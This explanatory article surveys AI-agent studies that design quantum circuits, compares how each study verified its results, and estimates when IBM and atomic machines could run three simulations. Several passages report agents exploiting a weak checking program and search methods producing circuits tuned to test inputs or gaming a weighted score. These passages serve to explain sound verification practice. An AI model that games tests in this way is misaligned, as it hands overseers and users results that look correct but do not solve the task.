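One of the resulting designs uses 935 logical qubits and 4,006,673 Toffoli gates for a complete point addition with 256-bit numbers. At Google's rate of four T gates per Toffoli gate, its spacetime volume is about 1.5 × 10¹⁰. Google's enzyme circuit is about 29 times larger by this measure, and its fusion circuit about 30,000 times larger.

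According to Antipov's headline, Claude cut the resources needed to break cryptography 17-fold. The figure compares one variant with the most compact earlier circuit, which needed 17 times as many gates but 11% fewer qubits. The factor would presumably be smaller against earlier circuits that used more qubits to save gates. Lin (林, 2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, notes that the study's public documentation gives no single baseline or improvement factor for this task.

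### Random tests and permitted failures

The evaluator could test these circuits quickly because they use kickmix gates, the restricted set that Google's agents also used at the start of their arcsine search. For each sampled input, the evaluator checks that the answer and phase are correct and that the scratch qubits return to zero.

Lin found that the test for point addition runs a circuit on 100,000 random inputs and accepts it if it fails on at most 20, or 0.02%. This is reasonable for some uses, since quantum algorithms can often tolerate small errors. But errors add up when an algorithm repeats a circuit. If it called a circuit with this failure rate 500 times, up to a tenth of the branches of its superposition could contain an error.

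Permitting failures also lets circuits use fewer operations or qubits. The point-addition circuit runs 533 rounds of divsteps, about a tenth fewer than the proven worst case of 590. In the DQI decoder, Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the circuit almost always needs to store at most one exceptional intermediate value. Claude reserved 19 qubits for that value instead of the hundreds that the worst case would require. About one run in 10,000 needs more space and fails, which the task allows. A comparison with older circuits is fair only if they were allowed to fail equally often.

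The Lean proof for point addition covers the 590-round limit and the method for recovering past choices. It does not cover the complete circuit or its gate count, whereas Google's proofs cover both. Google's arcsine specification also allows no failures on permitted inputs.

Anthropic concludes from the study that "practical quantum computers could arrive sooner than previously anticipated", but gives no date. The paper's abstract is more cautious, saying only that the results open the way for language models to help design new kinds of quantum algorithms. Some authors are affiliated with companies that would benefit from either conclusion. Gu did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, and Alek Kemeny works there. Mikhail Lukin is affiliated with Harvard and QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers.

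A later paper, *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), applied a similar process to financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the prices of other assets. Claude wrote a circuit and a program to choose its numerical weights, then corrected an error that testing had exposed in that program. The finished circuit has 524 qubits and 13,661 Toffoli gates. Its score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates, is 1.31 times lower than the reference circuit's, a much smaller gain than the decoder's. The circuit passed numerical tests but has not been proven correct.

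### Savings in gates that Google's measure ignores

In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) also used Claude but required exact checks instead of random tests. Both work at Phasecraft, a quantum algorithms company, and Flammia is also at Virginia Tech. Their paper is dated 23 October, before Google's appeared, so it is not a response to Google's result.

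They set three tasks in compilation, which turns an algorithm into a circuit for a particular machine. Across 19 submissions, the agents reduced the quantity they were optimising by 37%, 73% and up to 66% at the largest sizes tested.

The 37% is for encoding electrons in qubits. Exchanging two electrons flips the sign of their quantum state, which doesn't happen with qubits, so a simulation needs an encoding that reproduces the sign flip. The encoding represents basic operations on the electrons as strings of single-qubit operations. Each pair of strings must anticommute, so applying them in the opposite order flips the sign of the result. Shorter strings usually need fewer gates.

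The agents' best idea was to choose a string P and multiply it into every string that anticommutes with it. This preserves the relation between every pair of strings, so the encoding stays valid for any P, and the search can keep the choices that reduce the total length. For a grid of 225 sites, the total fell to 10,749, from 17,025 for the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding. But another standard encoding, with its sites in a suitable order, already reached 12,020, so the agents improved on it by about 11%.

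The 73% is for arranging a simulation on an 8 × 8 grid of qubits where only neighbours can interact, so the circuit has to bring distant qubits together with SWAP gates, which exchange two qubits. The agents' programs rank each possible swap by its effect 30 to 40 steps later. The published method used for comparison was weak here too. Before any agent took part, Crichigno and Flammia found that always picking the best immediate move beat it on every example they tried.

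The third task was to build certain eight-qubit circuits with as few CNOT gates as possible. The agents used up to 66% fewer CNOT gates than a standard method, and their circuits for up to four qubits are the smallest possible.

Google's spacetime cost leaves out Clifford gates, which include CNOT and SWAP gates. Savings in these gates would therefore hardly change Google's totals, but they could matter on machines that spend much of their time moving information between qubits.

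*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026) also addresses a part of the computation that Google's estimates omit. Lahiri and Marquardt, at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in Germany, use AI agents to design the Clifford circuits that prepare error-corrected qubits, apply logical gates to them and convert them from one error-correcting code to another. A program checks each circuit against an exhaustive list of possible faults. Such circuits will affect how many physical qubits a machine needs, but they do not change the size of Google's simulations.

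### Mistakes in the checking programs

Because an exact check can still test the wrong thing, Crichigno and Flammia tested each checking program before any agent could compete. Each program had to solve a case with a known answer, reject deliberately broken solutions and reproduce published results where these existed.

These tests exposed errors in two of the three programs. The program for electron encodings left out parts of the energy formula. The program for CNOT circuits checked the phases but not whether the circuit restored its qubits correctly afterwards, so a circuit could have skipped that step and passed with half the gates. Google's team dealt with a similar weakness only after agents had exploited it.

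The tests also revealed a flaw in a published benchmark. An earlier paper gave a total length of 237 for the Jordan–Wigner encoding of a 3 × 3 grid, but Crichigno and Flammia tried all 362,880 orderings of the nine sites and found that the minimum is 201.

They reject random tests because a search can find circuits that pass without solving the problem. They cite ECDSA.fail, a public challenge to improve circuits for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, where some approximate circuits were tuned to the test inputs. They also report each resource separately, because a search can exploit a weighted total by using more of one resource to save another. Google's agents optimised a single combined score, but all three simulation circuits used fewer qubits and fewer T gates than before.

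### A challenge for Shor's algorithm with proofs

Suresh, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm*, came closer to Google's method. The paper, dated 17 November, has two authors at the University of Maryland and two at the company Zapata Quantum. They set up an open competition, ForShor, in which people and AI agents can look for ways to reduce the resources needed to run Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers. They did not report a new AI-designed circuit.

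Most of the gates in Shor's algorithm go into multiplication. For numbers of n bits, it needs roughly n multiplications, each of which takes about n² gates with the school method, for a total that grows as n³. A faster method splits each number into k parts and replaces the k² products of parts with 2k − 1 products. The total then grows roughly as

n^(1 + log(2k − 1) / log k)

The exponent is about 2.58 for two parts and 2.46 for three, and it approaches 2 as the number of parts increases. But more parts also require more additions, and the best number at practical sizes is hard to predict. With at most three parts allowed, the best first split is into two parts for 60-bit numbers, three for 61 to 63 bits, two for 64, three for 65 and two for 66. Suresh and colleagues estimate that proving the best known design optimal for 2,048-bit numbers, with splits into up to eight parts, would take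 3.2 × 10⁵¹ processor hours.

Competitors may submit only a plan for these splits and the arithmetic between them. If Lean confirms that the plan meets a few fixed conditions, existing proofs guarantee that the complete factoring circuit is correct. Lean also proves how the gate count grows with the size of the number being factored. A separate program, Qualtran, estimates the resources for a particular size. Google's proofs, by contrast, give the gate count for one specific circuit directly.

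The fixed format gives agents fewer opportunities to cheat, but it also limits what they can invent. Google's largest fusion saving depended on moving the electrons to a spatial grid, which such narrow rules would have excluded.

Suresh and colleagues chose the format partly because they worry that AI-generated results that are correct but hard for experts to follow may accumulate faster than researchers can explain and absorb them. Their warning is about AI-generated research in general, but it also applies to Google's circuits, because a Lean proof shows that a circuit works without making clear which of its ideas are useful elsewhere. Google's researchers explained the main ideas in their paper, and Crichigno and Flammia required agents to submit notes with their programs.

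Other researchers have also used agents to write Lean proofs about quantum programs. In *QEDIA*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose affiliations include several universities and the company Atomic Inference, had AI agents build a library based on quantum Hoare logic, the kind of reasoning Google's library uses. The agents, supervised by people, proved that eleven known quantum programs are correct, including the quantum Fourier transform and phase estimation, but did not look for versions that need fewer quantum resources. Someone could also check Google's work by proving one of its circuits correct again with Ren and colleagues' definitions, which might reveal mistakes in Google's definitions.

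### How far the results support one another

The groups worked on different problems and checked their circuits in different ways.

| Group | What the AI designed | How the group checked it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirobokov and colleagues | complete simulations, arithmetic and search | proof in Lean | every permitted input, and the resources needed |
| Gu and colleagues | eight smaller routines | numerical tests | sampled inputs, with rare failures allowed in some tasks |
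| Crichigno and Flammia | encodings, layouts and CNOT circuits | exact checking programs | every size submitted |
| Lahiri and Marquardt | circuits for error-corrected qubits | exhaustive check of faults | the faults listed for each circuit |
| Suresh and colleagues | none yet; open to AI entries | proof in Lean | any valid plan, and how its gate count grows |

The two studies with the most similar results are the Harvard and Anthropic study by Gu and colleagues and *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* by Khattar and colleagues (2026). Khattar and colleagues also used AI agents to improve circuits and tested them on random inputs. They acknowledge an overlapping study, evidently Gu and colleagues', and say that they worked independently and in parallel. Both groups worked on the DQI decoder, the calculation of electric energies and the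 lookup tables used in chemistry simulations. Khattar and colleagues praise the other study's results but report that their own unpublished circuits improve on all three.

The last two of these routines are relevant to Google's simulations, where its agents found large savings in the electric-energy calculation for photochemistry and in the table lookups for the enzyme. This makes it more plausible that earlier circuits for these tasks could be improved considerably.

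The evidence is not fully independent, though. Tanuj Khattar, who co-wrote Google's paper and its fusion baseline, also appears to be the lead author on Khattar and colleagues' paper. Gu and colleagues built on the same earlier work on kickmix circuits as Khattar and colleagues. But the savings do not depend on one company's model, since Google used Gemini while Gu and colleagues, Crichigno and Flammia, and the derivative-pricing paper all used Claude.

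The groups' results agree that AI can find savings, but they agree much less on how large the savings are. Each group chose its own problems and baselines, and groups are more likely to publish successes than failures. The reported gains range from 1.31-fold for one pricing circuit to 290-fold for arcsine, and the Phasecraft results show how much a weak baseline can inflate a gain. None of the other groups tried to reproduce Google's improvement factors for complete simulations.

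## When quantum computers could run the three simulations

The enzyme calculation is much closer to feasible than the other two. It could run on a medium-term machine, while the fusion and photochemistry simulations need an application-scale one. The table compares each circuit with Preskill's example of an early machine (100 logical qubits and a million operations) and with the two larger machines Google's researchers described.

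| | Enzyme | Fusion | Photochemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 333 | 4,338 | 6,033 |
| T gates per run | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ on average | 1.00 × 10¹¹ for one femtosecond |
| Runs for a useful result | one or two, with a good starting state | 500 for one stopping power | about 25 for a rough yield, each lasting many femtoseconds |
| Early machine | 3.3 times too many qubits, 1,300 times too many gates | 43 times too many qubits, 106,000 times too many gates | 60 times too many qubits, 100,000 times too many gates |
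| Medium-term machine (midpoint) | within range | 4.3 times too many qubits, 106 times too many gates | 6 times too many qubits, 100 times too many gates |
| Application-scale machine | fits easily | within range | within range for up to about three femtoseconds |

The most feasible calculation is also the one chemists need least, because ordinary computers have already solved the 58-orbital enzyme model.

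### IBM's plans for error-corrected machines

IBM builds quantum computers from superconducting circuits and publishes targets for both logical qubits and gates. Its roadmap gives target dates of 2029 for the company's first fault-tolerant computer, Starling, and 2033 or later for a larger one, Blue Jay. EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits* repeated the 2029 date on 28 November 2026.

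| | Starling | Blue Jay |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | 2029 | 2033 or later |
| Logical qubits | 200 | 2,000 |
| Gates | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Enzyme circuit | 1.7 times too many qubits, 13 times too many gates | qubits fit, 1.3 times too many gates |
| Fusion circuit | 22 times too many qubits, 1,060 times too many gates | 2.2 times too many qubits, 106 times too many gates |
| Photochemistry circuit | 30 times too many qubits, 1,000 times too many gates | 3 times too many qubits, 100 times too many gates |

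For the enzyme calculation, Starling's gate limit is harder to meet than its qubit limit. Low and colleagues describe circuits for this kind of calculation that need only 20 to 30 logical qubits beyond those that store the molecule. The enzyme model would then need about 140 in total, well within Starling's 200. But these circuits save qubits by repeating more of the computation, so they would exceed the gate limit by even more than the agents' circuit does.

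Blue Jay would come close to running the agents' enzyme circuit, and a machine can sometimes complete a circuit that exceeds its gate limit. Suppose a machine rated for a billion gates makes one error per billion gates on average. It would complete the agents' circuit without an error about 27% of the time, and the baseline circuit about 10% of the time. If the machine could detect its failed runs, the agents' circuit would take about four attempts and the baseline about ten. The fusion circuit would have practically no chance of finishing. IBM states its targets in "gates" or "operations", and if these include Clifford gates, the table understates how far all three circuits are from running on IBM's machines.

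IBM has reached some intermediate goals. In August 2026, it announced that it had connected its first modular cryogenic systems, which keep the processors cold, and said that Starling was on course. In September, it released new Nighthawk processors, its current general-purpose chips. IBM (2025) had also scheduled a processor called Kookaburra for 2026. It should combine a memory for logical qubits with a unit that computes with them. It is unclear whether IBM has finished Kookaburra.

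Existing machines are still far from these targets. IBM (2026) announced in November that the next version of Nighthawk will accurately run 10,000 operations without full error correction. The enzyme circuit has 131,000 times that many T gates. Plans also change at short notice. *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that IBM will link two Nighthawk processors instead of nine. IBM intends to reach the same total number of qubits in 2027 with larger processors.

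The table covers only IBM. Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and other companies have their own plans, some for very different hardware, and one of them may build a suitable machine first.

### How long each calculation would take

Low and colleagues assume a superconducting machine that checks for errors every microsecond and has a reaction time of 10 microseconds. The reaction time is the delay between measuring a qubit and knowing which operation to apply next. If every T gate had to wait for the previous one, the machine would perform one about every 10 microseconds:

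running time = number of T gates × 10 microseconds

This is an illustrative rate for future hardware, a tenth of the million T gates a second in the earlier examples. It is close to another figure that Low and colleagues use, 25 microseconds per Toffoli gate, or about 6 microseconds per T gate.

| Calculation | T gates | Time at 10 microseconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme, one energy | 1.31 × 10⁹ | 3.6 hours |
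| Fusion, average run | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 12 days |
| Fusion, longest run | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 22 days |
| Fusion, all 500 runs | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 17 years |
| Photochemistry, 1 femtosecond | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 12 days |
| Photochemistry, 100 femtoseconds | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 years |
| Photochemistry, 25 runs of 100 femtoseconds | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 79 years |

With the baseline circuits, an average fusion run would take 111 days and all 500 would take 152 years. The agents' circuits would shorten these times a great deal, but a machine that could hold the new fusion circuit and control its errors would still take too long to produce one stopping power, unless it performed T gates faster or shared the work with other machines.

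The 500 fusion runs are independent, so they can easily be divided among several machines. Ten machines would finish in about 20 months, and 500 machines in about three weeks, the length of the longest run. But ten machines would need 43,380 logical qubits in total, ten times as many as one machine. For photochemistry, 25 machines could each take one run, but each run would still last more than three years because each simulated femtosecond starts from the state the previous one produced.

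A single machine can also perform T gates in parallel, but it needs more qubits for the additional magic-state factories and for the space to deliver the magic states. The T depth, the longest chain of T gates that must run in sequence, limits the speed-up. Google's specifications count the total number of T gates, so its proofs do not show how much faster the three circuits could run in parallel.

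Low and colleagues worked out this trade-off for a similar calculation, the lowest energy of a 54-orbital model of the FeMo-cofactor.

| Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|
| 89,000 | under a month |
| 200,000 | under a day |
| 1.1 million | 1.1 hours |
| 2.0 million | 48 minutes |

The first extra qubits help most. Slightly more than doubling the number of qubits from 89,000 makes the calculation about 30 times faster, but going from 1.1 million to 2 million cuts the time by only about a quarter. In the faster versions, most of the Toffoli gates rotate orbitals, and many of these gates can run at once. The agents' enzyme circuit also uses most of its T gates for such rotations, so it might speed up in a similar way. However, its subroutines reuse the same scratch qubits one after another, and running them in parallel would require more qubits.

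### From logical to physical qubits

The usual way to protect a logical qubit on a superconducting chip is the surface code, which spreads it over a square patch of physical qubits. A patch with code distance d needs about 2d² of them. Half hold the data, and the other half check for errors. For hardware in which about one physical operation in a thousand fails, Low and colleagues estimate that the chance of a logical error in an active patch during each one-microsecond round of checks is

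3.5⁻ᵈ / 30

Increasing the distance by two makes logical errors about 12 times rarer. A computation that runs longer or uses more patches needs a greater distance because it has more opportunities for error.

Low and colleagues also give a simple rule for estimating the size of a machine. It adds 50% to the number of logical qubits for moving information around, adds 15 patches for each magic-state factory, and multiplies the total by 2d². With five factories, the agents' enzyme circuit needs

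333 × 1.5 + 5 × 15 ≈ 575 patches

575 × 2 × 23² ≈ 610,000 physical qubits

At 10 microseconds per T gate, 23 is the smallest distance that keeps the chance of a logical error during the run below 10%. The same method gives these estimates for all three simulations:

| Simulation | Code distance, baseline → new | Physical qubits, baseline → new | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | 24 → 23 | 920,000 → 610,000 | 34% |
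| Fusion | 31 → 29 | 16 million → 11 million | 33% |
| Photochemistry | 31 → 29 | 18 million → 15 million | 15% |

These figures are rough: they ignore errors in the magic states, and Low and colleagues warn that such simple rules tend to be very loose. For the FeMo-cofactor, their rule gives 262,500 physical qubits, about three times as many as their detailed design requires. The comparison between old and new circuits is more reliable than the totals because both estimates use the same rule.

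The agents' 11.8-fold improvement for fusion makes the required machine only about a third smaller. Using one-ninth as many T gates mainly shortens the run, and it reduces the number of physical qubits only by allowing a slightly smaller code distance.

### How better error correction shrinks the machine

The estimates above assume that increasing the code distance by two makes logical errors 12 times rarer, but on Google's Willow chip it made them only about twice as rare. At Willow's rate, the distance would have to increase about 3.6 times as much for the same improvement in reliability. The number of physical qubits in a patch grows with the square of the distance, so the machine would need roughly 13 times as many. Better physical qubits could therefore shrink the machine far more than the agents' circuits do, and would help the old circuits just as much.

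Better error-correcting codes can also help without any change to the algorithm. Low and colleagues designed a way to store logical qubits up to 4.5 times more densely than in ordinary surface-code patches. First, neighbouring patches merge, which removes much of the space wasted on their boundaries and fits up to twice as many logical qubits in the same area. Second, the machine performs extra checks on whole columns of logical qubits. These catch errors that individual patches miss, so the code can use a smaller distance and still be reliable enough.

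The machine can't compute directly on logical qubits in this dense storage, so it first has to move them into ordinary patches, which takes time. Low and colleagues prove that many simulations can work this way because each step needs only limited communication between a large, slow memory and a small, fast workspace. Together with improved circuits, the method reduces the smallest machine for the 54-orbital FeMo-cofactor model from 3.2 million physical qubits in their previous estimate to 89,000, a factor of 36. Most of that reduction comes from the codes. The smaller machine takes nearly a month instead of three hours.

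They report similar results for the enzyme model. Their smallest machine for a 56-orbital model of another catalyst has 79,000 physical qubits, so the 58-orbital enzyme model would probably need around 100,000.

Dense storage might also suit the other two simulations, where over 90% of the logical qubits store particles. At the full density, the fusion simulation's 3,948 particle qubits would fit in the space of about 880 ordinary patches. But the agents' fusion circuit transforms every electron between two descriptions in each walk step, so it would have to fetch them all from storage every step. Nobody has calculated how much this would slow it down.

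These savings are only theoretical. Low and colleagues simulated the merged patches in detail but not the extra checks on columns. They assumed that a decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred, would handle those checks ideally.

A still larger reduction might be possible with machines that use single atoms as qubits. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* that such machines can need 100 to 1,000 atoms for each logical qubit. In March 2026, researchers at the start-up Oratomic and their co-authors, including Preskill, published a method that needs about three. At that rate, storing all the logical qubits would take about 1,000 atoms for the enzyme circuit, 13,000 for the fusion circuit, and 18,000 for the photochemistry circuit. A working machine would need more atoms to make magic states and perform gates.

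Jeff Thompson, a Princeton professor who also runs a competing company, told Ostrovsky that many of the paper's assumptions are untested. He added that it is "very easy" to shrink a quantum computer on paper "if you just assume better qubits". The method does not help superconducting machines such as IBM's.

Using fewer atoms would not make the calculations faster, and atomic machines generally operate more slowly than superconducting ones. An atomic machine that took a millisecond per T gate, for example, would need 15 days for the enzyme circuit and more than three years for an average fusion run. On such a machine, the agents' reduction in T gates could matter more than their reduction in qubits.

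### The savings that early machines would require

Shirobokov and colleagues write that their simulations need further improvements of several orders of magnitude to run on early hardware. An early machine's million operations would allow only about 21 for each of the enzyme circuit's 47,487 walk steps, and each step now takes roughly 27,400 T gates. A fusion run averages 747,000 steps, which would leave barely more than one operation per step, and the photochemistry circuit has more steps than an early machine has operations.

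The simulations would therefore need far fewer steps, not just less computation per step. That would require a more compact description of the problem, a less accurate answer, a shorter simulated time or a different method.

Shirobokov and colleagues propose two changes that could reduce the number of steps: dropping the requirement for correct behaviour on impossible states, and letting agents choose how to factorise a molecule's energy formula. They also propose letting agents design the algorithm and chip layout together, or minimise qubits or T depth where these matter more than spacetime cost.

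Shirobokov and colleagues do not estimate how much these changes would save. As a rough guide, researchers and agents reduced the number of T gates needed for the enzyme model 24-fold between 2022 and 2026. Another 24-fold reduction would bring the number down to about 55 million, which is within Starling's planned limit but still about 55 times as many as an early machine could perform.

### The case that algorithms and hardware will meet sooner

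That example shows why some researchers expect useful calculations sooner than hardware plans alone imply. Shirobokov and colleagues describe algorithms closing the gap "from above" while hardware grows "from below". If a circuit needs a tenth of the resources and machines become ten times more capable, the gap shrinks a hundredfold. Better error correction shrinks it further by letting the same number of physical qubits support more logical ones.

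AI may speed up more than one of these. According to Ostrovsky, the key algorithms behind Oratomic's design at first performed about 1,000 times worse than the team needed. Robert Huang, one of the researchers, then used language models to search for better versions and got a large improvement. He said that without AI his team would probably have concluded that the approach was impossible. The team spent months checking the result, and automatic proofs like Google's might shorten that work.

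In cryptography, lower estimates have already changed some plans. Oratomic and Google both published papers in March 2026 suggesting that a quantum computer could break common encryption with fewer resources than experts had thought. Within about a week, the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for preparing forward to 2029. The US standards agency's deadline was 2035. This shows that experts take such estimates seriously, but companies that protect data have to prepare for the earliest plausible date, so their deadlines don't predict when chemists will have a working machine for their simulations.

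Progress may also slow from its recent rate. The easiest savings tend to come first, and the agents' improvement on the well-studied enzyme problem was much smaller than on the other two. Hardware may fall behind schedule, and a better algorithm cannot make up for physical qubits that are too unreliable.

### Why a tenfold saving is not a fixed number of years

How much earlier a cheaper algorithm could run depends on how fast machines are improving at the time. If a machine's capacity grows by a factor g each year, a saving by a factor s brings the date forward by

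log(s) / log(g) years

IBM plans for Blue Jay, due in 2033 at the earliest, to have ten times as many logical qubits and run ten times as many gates as Starling, due in 2029. At that rate, cutting an algorithm's requirements tenfold would let it run four years sooner. But IBM also expects improved Nighthawk processors to run 15,000 gates in 2028, a year before Starling runs 100 million. At that faster rate, a tenfold cut in gates would let the algorithm run only about three months sooner. The jump is so large because Starling will be IBM's first machine with full error correction.

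The number of years saved also depends on whether machines reach the required number of qubits or gates last. The next table assumes that both capacities grow tenfold every four years.

| Simulation | Date moves forward if gates are the last obstacle | Date moves forward if qubits are the last obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 3.8 years | 5 to 6 months |
| Photochemistry | 3.6 years | less than 3 weeks |
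| Enzyme | 11 months | 8 months |

If IBM's planned pace continued past 2033, gate count would be the last obstacle for fusion and photochemistry. IBM's machines would be able to run enough gates for an average fusion run in about 2041 with the cheaper circuits, compared with 2045 with the baseline. These dates only illustrate the formula, because IBM has published no plans for such machines and gives 2033 as the earliest date for Blue Jay. A company that could add gates easily but struggled to add qubits would gain months at most from the cheaper circuits.

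Quantum computers also arrive in generations, so reducing a circuit's requirements may let a calculation run several years earlier or no earlier at all. Blue Jay would have enough qubits for the baseline enzyme circuit, so the lower qubit count makes no difference there. On a machine with 400 logical qubits, the calculation could run only with the lower count.
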